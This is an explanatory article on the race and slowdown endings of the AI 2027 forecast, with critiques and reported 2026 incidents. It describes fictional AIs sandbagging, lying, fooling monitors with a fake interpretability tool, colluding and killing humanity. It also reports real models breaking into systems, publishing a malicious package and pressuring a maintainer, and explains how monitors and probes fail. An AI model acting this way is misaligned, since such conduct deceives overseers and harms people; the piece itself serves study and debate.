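# The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

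## How AI 2027 came to have two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast about artificial intelligence in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that makes predictions about AI, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company from mid-2025 to October 2027, as its AIs take over AI research and surpass the people supervising them. That October, a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to reassess, and people, or at least a small group of them, stay in charge.

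Five people wrote AI 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated American limits on chip exports to China and AI models that reason in written steps, more than a year before ChatGPT. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a top record in competitions, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered part-time from October 2024, according to his announcement of the project, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland described who did what in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Larsen joined about six months later, Dean worked out the forecasts for computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make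 them more engaging.

### The story before the split

AI 2027 calls the leading American developer OpenBrain and its main Chinese rival DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies. OpenBrain focuses on building AIs that speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it leaves out gains from adding more computing power, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It reaches 4 in March, when Agent-3, OpenBrain's third generation of AI, overtakes the best human programmers, and then rises to 10 in June, 25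 in August and 50 in September.

China fully joins the race in 2026, when its government starts pooling the country's AI researchers and chips behind DeepCent. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. By August DeepCent is two months behind. A developer's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is in time, and this two-month lead affects every later argument about caution.

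Meanwhile OpenBrain's staff lose the ability to check what they have built. They train each model to adopt the Spec, a document that states the goals and rules they want their AIs to follow. But training favours whatever scores well, and outside a fairly narrow set of checkable tasks the scoring cannot separate honest answers from answers that only look honest. A model can therefore end up misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend. AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned in that it tries to look good to OpenBrain, though it isn't plotting anything. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any human, is "adversarially" misaligned, meaning that it also schemes against the company. It plans to design a successor that serves Agent-4 and ignores the Spec.

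The models also become harder to read. Until early 2027 they reason in a written chain of thought that people can follow. Agent-3 switches to what *AI 2027* calls neuralese, in which the model passes long lists of numbers back to itself. These can carry over a thousand times more information than words, but people can't read them. Humans need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. By September OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, whose neuralese Agent-3 can't read either. Much of the story depends on this one technical guess. *AI 2027* concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

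In October 2027, warnings about Agent-4 reach the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The two endings split at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. Both continue towards superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

### Writing it one period at a time

The authors started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and kept going until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI policy or AI engineering. They write that they weren't aiming for any particular ending when they reached the race ending.

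In the AXRP interview, Lifland himself raised a known flaw in asking "what happens next?" Suppose each month carries a 3% chance that something extraordinary happens. Over the thirty months from publication to the branch point, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%, but a writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will include none, and the story will be too calm. The authors tried to correct for this, but Lifland suspects they didn't go far enough.

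On broad questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would step in, the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely. But they also wanted the story to be concrete, so for the details they had to pick one possibility out of many. For example, the AIs in the story end up valuing things like knowledge and influence for their own sake, though these began as means to other ends. Lifland recalled that the team gave that outcome perhaps 10% or 20%. So when the authors call the scenario plausible, they mean that its general shape is plausible, and nobody should expect the specific chain of events to come true.

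The team wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and went through several versions of it. Lifland, trying to recall the main reasons, said it seemed valuable to assume success, ask what it would look like, and find the decisions that separate it from failure. The team also worried that a single, catastrophic ending would make them look more certain of catastrophe than they were.

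Lifland also told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months proved too short to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI to hold the goals its developers intend). They couldn't make it realistic, because a longer slowdown needed governments to behave in ways the team found very hard to believe. When the interviewer suggested that humanity gets luckier in the published version than it should, Lifland agreed.

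### What the authors claim for each ending

AI 2027 presents the race ending as the most plausible outcome. It presents the slowdown ending only as the most likely route to humans remaining in control from the same branch point, with a misaligned AI and a great deal of power already in a few hands. The slowdown ending is limited as advice because it begins in October 2027, after most of the mistakes, and doesn't cover how to avoid reaching that point.

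The authors say outright that neither ending is a recommendation. They do not endorse many of the choices in either branch. They do endorse one: in a note placed just before the split, they write that the "slowdown" choice is better than the "race" choice. An appendix to the version by Kokotajlo and colleagues calls the slowdown ending their best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through". The ingredients they list are luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, intense technical work, and virtuous people winning power struggles. They add that it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and that it isn't a plan they think anyone should aim for. (Their own recommendation came later, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.)

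In the same appendix, AI 2027 complains that many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. It withdraws even this claim in a footnote, because private conversations suggest that most people at the leading companies expect something closer to the race ending and think it will be fine because the AIs won't be misaligned in the first place. AI 2027 asks these people to write down their own version of success in about ten pages.

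AI 2027 attaches no probability to either ending, and Lifland gave none when AXRP asked him why there were two. He said that the team finds both plausible, and that the authors would give different figures for how well the slowdown ending's gamble pays off. This is a gap in a project that quantifies almost everything else. It could also mislead readers, because "most plausible" describes the race ending as a whole, and the last step, in which the AI kills all humans, is much less certain. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do this below 50%, and he recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

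### How the dates have held up

The title has caused some confusion. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level across the board. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later because they also allowed that it might take much longer. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and Lifland's was around 2031. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because "it would be annoying to change". The authors added a clarifying note to the website in November 2025.

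They have also marked their own work. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. Measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In July they added that newer data suggested something more like 75%. The average hides a wide spread:

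- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model got 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding task that AIs can handle. This grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their website, which contained an error.
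- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had decided that their starting estimate for early 2025 was too high.

The last item matters most for the two endings because the whole crisis of 2027 comes from AIs speeding up AI research. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the committee would vote in early 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

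Within two months they had reversed direction and were shortening their forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) track a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's measure was doubling faster than they had assumed, and a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts again slightly.

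On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if a new METR report on Anthropic was right, AI was now speeding up overall AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

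The post's figure of 1.7 is conditional and depends on uncertain estimates. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and estimated that the company's scores on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then offered a "guess" that AI accounts for about 80% of the current extra speed. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the post's 1.7, whereas four fifths of an extra 0.1 would be barely noticeable. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that.

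Still, the authors' forecasts are again close to where they started. In AI 2027, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027, two months before the vote. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down in the meantime, though the same post urges companies to slow down.

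## The committee's decision and the race ending

When the Oversight Committee meets in *AI 2027*, nobody can point to anything harmful that Agent-4 has done. The researchers who want to stop using it have several findings, but each could have an innocent explanation.

One piece of evidence comes from adding noise, or random changes, to a neural network's numbers. Noise usually makes a network worse at its work, but when Agent-3 adds it to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other tasks. This would make sense if Agent-4 were deliberately doing those alignment tasks badly and the noise disrupted the sabotage. But AI models have many quirks that nobody can explain, and this could be one of them.

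OpenBrain also uses probes. To build one, researchers record a model's internal activity during many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people, and train a detector to recognise the pattern. The probes suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. It has to think about these things when it does alignment research, but the probes also go off when it is working on something else. The probes also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm so far has been false.

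Finally, the alignment team has studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers make misaligned on purpose. These experiments show fairly clearly that if Agent-4 were scheming, OpenBrain's training wouldn't remove the scheming and its tests wouldn't detect it. They don't show that Agent-4 is scheming, but they do mean that its good behaviour in staged tests is only weak evidence that it isn't, especially as the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work and it can tell them apart.

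The less worried staff also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure datacentre. But Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and the monitoring is thin. According to a footnote to the scenario, if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run, it can check only a tenth of what Agent-4 computes. The authors think it very plausible that a real company wouldn't catch the scheming at all, so their fictional committee may be better informed than a real one would be.

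### From the memo to the vote

The alignment researchers set out their worries in an internal memo. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

Then a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House, already nervous about the speed of AI progress, also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee. It considers replacing the CEO but backs off when employees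 protest, so the company's leaders help judge their own AI.

The concerned researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that an AI takeover is a serious risk if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The government could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely.

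The CEO pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. The plan is attractive because it seems to require little sacrifice. The best argument against it is that the model-organism experiments showed OpenBrain can't tell whether such training has worked.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The outcome changes because two members vote differently on the same evidence. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears.

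### A simple model of the choice

Much of the argument is about whether the evidence is conclusive, but the committee doesn't need conclusive evidence. A small model shows why. It is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project did not write it. It uses four probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned.
- *a* is the chance that racing with a misaligned AI ends in a takeover.
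- *b* is the chance that slowing down prevents that takeover.
- *c* is the added chance that a rival wins if OpenBrain slows down.

Slowing down is the better choice when

*m* × *a* × *b* × (loss from takeover) > *c* × (loss if the rival wins).

Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2. If a rival's victory would be half as bad as a takeover, the committee should slow down once it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned. If the two would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

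Ambiguous evidence can easily move someone across the lower threshold. A committee member who initially sees a 20% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and who thinks the warning signs are three times as likely to come from a misaligned AI as from an aligned one, should raise that estimate to about 43%. That is high enough to vote for slowing down if a Chinese victory would be half as bad as an AI takeover, but not if it would be equally bad, so two members who agree about Agent-4 could still vote differently.

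The size of the lead matters as much as the evidence. If a longer lead cut *c* to 0.1, both thresholds would halve. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned in the story, so a Chinese victory might end in a takeover too, which makes the two losses more alike and strengthens the case for racing. The model also leaves out that slowing down is easier to reverse. The committee could stop for a few weeks, study Agent-4 and speed up again, losing less of its lead than in a full slowdown, but it couldn't undo a takeover by Agent-4.

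### How the race ending unfolds

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the safety measures are quick fixes, such as a change to the Spec and a bit of retraining. The warning signs go away, and OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that the danger is gone. But Agent-4 is still misaligned and now acts more carefully.

Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5. Like its makers, it has to work out how to give a new AI the right goals, and its own goals are a jumble. But it has 300,000 copies running at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers on the project. Agent-4 puts off most of the hard questions by building Agent-5 around a single aim, making the world safe for Agent-4. It does much of this work openly, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks very similar to research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec.

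People still have a chance to notice Agent-4's deception, because the weaker AIs flag some of its lies. When the alignment team asks it to explain itself, Agent-4 pretends that the research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing answers. The team writes more urgent memos, and the company ignores them.

Agent-5 arrives in November 2027. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up with it and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely shows Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. It gives Agent-5 more freedom to run datacentres, lobby the government and help the military.

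That month China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and he fears that American AI could bring down his government. His own safety researchers have also frightened him with their case that the AIs are misaligned. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. At the vote a month earlier, the opponents of a slowdown had called a treaty unlikely and warned that America's lead was too short to risk. A treaty is now on offer and the lead has grown, but they treat the longer lead as a reason to keep going.

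By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. Nothing looks wrong at the time, because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

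In 2028 the monitoring system fails completely. Agent-5 thinks at about 200 times human speed, so its copies go through roughly a century of their own history in half a year. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and it manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to give theirs up. Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what is happening, and it and Agent-5 agree to support each other against the humans. Each AI tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

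In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace deal. America and China will replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans make the switch. But Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival. People enjoy a generous basic income and cures for most diseases, and to most of them alignment seems to have been solved.

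By early 2030 the robot economy is running out of room. Consensus-1 expands around people for about three months and then finds them too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

### Could people defend themselves?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to these last steps in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He sets aside whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He complains that the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, although medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

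Buterin starts with the biological attack. He estimates that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant testing by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which by his estimate would stop even measles from spreading. Routine genetic sequencing of the air could also detect a quiet virus before anyone triggered it. He doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of even partly failing.

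He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If superintelligent AIs can find every bug, developers can use them to fix the bugs before release. A person facing a highly persuasive AI could have a slightly weaker one on their side to point out the tricks. For all this to work, local authorities must control their own physical security, and the leading AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once or be in control of what people read and hear.

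Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asked who would build these defences. In the race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to people, at least not in time. Abram Demski added that the best AIs are all allied, so they could fail to produce any defence that mattered, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, suggesting that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare them with the AI's own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted this would work. He thought the AI could fund impressive-looking projects and skip the ones that would stop it, and people would never agree that this proved anything.

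Lukas Finnveden argued that a whole company determined to build defences would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted that this differed from the situation he had imagined, in which the leaders trust the AI. He also said that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story, which the team was under pressure to keep short and simple.

Buterin's argument makes extinction look less certain, but it does less to show that people would keep control. In the story, AIs are deep inside both militaries by 2028 and have captured government and media by 2030, so at least two of his three conditions fail. Defences would have to be in place, under someone else's control, before officials came to trust Agent-5. In the illustrative model, good defences lower *a*. If *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the 25% threshold rises to 50%, which seems to favour racing, but the same defences would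 also protect people from a rival's AI, which makes losing the race less terrible and lowers the threshold again. Buterin still wants to slow down. He thinks racing to beat China is especially risky because nothing would be left to oppose a dominant AI that turned out to be misaligned.

### Real warning signs in 2026

OpenBrain has hints about what Agent-4 is thinking but can't point to a harmful act. Investigators had the opposite problem in 2026. They had detailed records of what some real models had done but couldn't be sure why.

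*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to find hidden data on a simulated network and were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

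Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted these statements and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had rerun the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly continued as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also studied its internal activity, much as OpenBrain does with its probes, and found only weak evidence that its statements might not match its internal state.

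Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless in pursuing their task. It found no hidden goals, no coordination between copies and no attempt to evade oversight. This makes them closer to the scenario's Agent-3 than to the scheming Agent-4. However, a new monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. In *AI 2027*, oversight fails after the AIs stop thinking in English, but this monitor would have failed even though Mythos 5 was still writing in English.

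The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. This time the testers had given the models internet access on purpose. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the model's 43 runs.

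Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation for AISI. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

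AISI has since tightened its security and monitoring, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, added new tests and monitors, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also kept releasing models, including Mythos 5.1 by early September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's response roughly matches what OpenBrain's CEO proposes, which is more safety training, closer monitoring and continued development, although he doesn't offer an outside investigation. Anthropic also had much less reason than OpenBrain to suspect a plot.

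The newer models look better. In a simulated version of one hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and another new model, Claude Opus 5. But in a replication of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

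## The slowdown ending and whether it could work

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 keeps running after the committee's vote. The members who want to keep racing are still powerful, so OpenBrain first takes the smaller step of locking the memory bank that all the copies of Agent-4 share. Until then, half a million copies could exchange thoughts that nobody else could read. Now they have to message each other in English on Slack.

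Individual copies of Agent-4 may still be misaligned, but they can't easily coordinate. They also have to maintain the lies Agent-4 has already told, and many copies have to invent new lies to do so. The alignment team searches for these lies using weaker AIs that are fast enough to read every message, then uses the lies to train a lie detector.

### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers go back over Agent-4's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research, much as police interview suspects separately.

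The isolated copies all give the same excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. That excuse works in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending expert questioners keep asking about the details, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. With the help of the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding its results so that it could align the next AI to itself. The committee gets this conclusive evidence only because it voted to slow down. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

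### From Safer-1 to superintelligence

The enlarged team tries dozens of approaches to alignment at once, and the result is a model called Safer-1. Most of the resources go to making the AI think in English again, without training its thoughts to look nice. If researchers punished a model for writing down bad thoughts, it might keep having them and learn not to write them down.

Safer-1 is still misaligned because OpenBrain trains it much like Agent-4, in a way that rewards deception and the pursuit of power. But people can read its reasoning, so they would notice any serious plotting and can see exactly how its goals differ from the Spec. The team tries a series of training methods, each time comparing the goals it intended with those that appear in the model's reasoning. Hundreds more researchers join, and by January 2028 the team has Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning people can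 also read.

After that, people have to rely on AIs to check other AIs. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and Safer-2 can read its thoughts but humans can't. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April. The tests suggest that Safer-4 is aligned, but AIs wrote most of them, and researchers disagree about whether to trust the results. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

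Small doubts add up in a chain like this. Suppose each model from Safer-2 onwards has a 90% chance of being aligned if the one before it was. Safer-4 then has about a 73% chance of being aligned, and after ten models the chance falls to 35%. These numbers are only an illustration, and later models might be much better at checking than earlier ones. But in the story every step goes right, and the researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late.

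### What the slowdown costs

Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, but Safer-1 speeds it up only by a factor of 20. In each month that OpenBrain uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4, it therefore makes 20 months of progress at the human pace instead of 70, a loss of a little over four years.

By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead, and its AIs are about as capable as DeepCent's. Slower research explains only part of this. OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 in August and 50 in September, so its two-month lead equaled roughly 75 months of progress at the human pace. If DeepCent made the same progress in October and November, it would gain 75 months while OpenBrain gained 40, and OpenBrain would still be 40 months ahead. On this rough estimate, about half of the loss comes from replacing Agent-4 with a less capable design. A company that only agreed to work more slowly would lose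 much less of its lead, but it would still be using the AI it didn't trust.

The government makes up for the loss by giving OpenBrain more chips. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the projects of the five next-largest American AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Their leaders agree in return for concessions, including a role in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's 10%. Because AIs now do all the research in both countries, brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

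By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. In the illustrative model of the committee's choice, the merger lowers *c*, the added chance that a rival wins if OpenBrain slows down. But the President can order such a merger only once, so if the researchers discovered another problem in March, there would be no comparable reserve of American chips left for a second slowdown.

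Superintelligence arrives about four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. That delay is very short compared with the one in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own later proposal, which would put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### What stays the same

The name "slowdown" fits only the first few months. In December 2027, China fears that America's advantage in chips will become insurmountable. It wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Engineers think they could verify an agreement, but neither government is convinced or wants to be seen giving in, so they don't reach one. In February, Safer-3 tells the President he can hold back and let China overtake, race to win, or make a deal, and he chooses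 to race.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Designs its successor | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Leading American AI | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Leading Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Mutual slowdown with China | The President refuses | Talks fail, and the President chooses to race |
| Peace deal designed by the AIs | 2029, between two AIs that don't care about people | 2028, between one that does and one that doesn't |
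| Power in 2030 | The AIs have it, and they kill almost everyone | The committee has it, unless it has given it up |

China's leaders suspect their AI has the same problem as Agent-4, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They settle for a quick fix that seems likely to work. By June, Safer-4 strongly suspects that its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned, and American diplomats offer the Chinese a set of tests. DeepCent-2 passes them, but it is in charge of security at the datacentres where the tests run.

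In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants resources for its own research and would willingly betray the Chinese population to get them. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and can do more or less as it likes on Earth. To enforce the deal, they design Consensus-1, much as the AIs do in the race ending, and present it to the public as part of a peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the treaty.

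People survive in this ending because one of the two AIs in the negotiation wants them to. The rivalry, the robot factories and the secret bargain are much like those in the race ending. In 2030 the Chinese government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and it falls in a bloodless coup. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

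### Who controls the AIs?

The merger that saves OpenBrain's lead also puts the world's most powerful technology under a single committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. An obvious way to do it would be to give the AIs secret loyalties, so that they appeared to obey the government while working for a few people.

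*AI 2027* describes several obstacles. The full committee has to approve changes to the Spec, and every member can read everyone's conversation logs with the AIs, so no member can secretly ask an AI for help plotting against the others. The AIs' readable reasoning also makes secret loyalties harder to hide. Before the 2028 election, the committee agrees to give both main parties the same access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press.

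This arrangement can't last, because people will sooner or later realise how much power the committee has and demand that it hand that power to democratic institutions. AI 2027 says the committee might or might not comply. Members who favour democracy could alert Congress, and if the committee was split, the AIs wouldn't all be working against Congress. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public. But other members may be ambitious, or may fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. A superintelligence could also offer them a way to take power with little risk and no violence. If they took power, they could probably keep it indefinitely.

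According to AI 2027, the members most likely fight this out among themselves in 2028, when Safer-4 can already foresee the problem. The public might not learn the result for years. So even if all the technical work succeeds, the ending leaves open whether most people have any say in their future.

### Would anyone really slow down?

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms considers only the race ending realistic and writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the piece, but the views are his own. He accepts that the authors didn't intend the slowdown ending to be realistic and calls it an exercise in hope, but he suspects he finds it even less likely than they do.

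Some of his doubts are about people. He thinks that people's worry about misalignment depends heavily on their prior beliefs, and that leaders used to managing people will conclude that they need better oversight when they need a fundamentally different kind of mind. That conclusion is close to the CEO's compromise. The story does allow for such leaders, since the committee only narrowly votes to slow down. But within weeks of the vote, the same committee gives up its best AI and accepts the loss of its lead.

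Harms also expects any country that goes back to weaker models to be overtaken. He thinks that if America and China both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take models to other countries and start again there. He believes only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. The story addresses the risk of being overtaken with the merger, which gives OpenBrain enough chips to catch up with China, but it deals less well with American rivals. Harms expects the leading American companies to stay very close together, and if one were only weeks behind, it could overtake OpenBrain in October, before the merger.

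He is just as sceptical about the election. If the government is this deeply involved in AI, he expects Donald Trump to try for a third term, and the resulting fight could break up the cooperation that the ending depends on.

### Why does Agent-4 give in?

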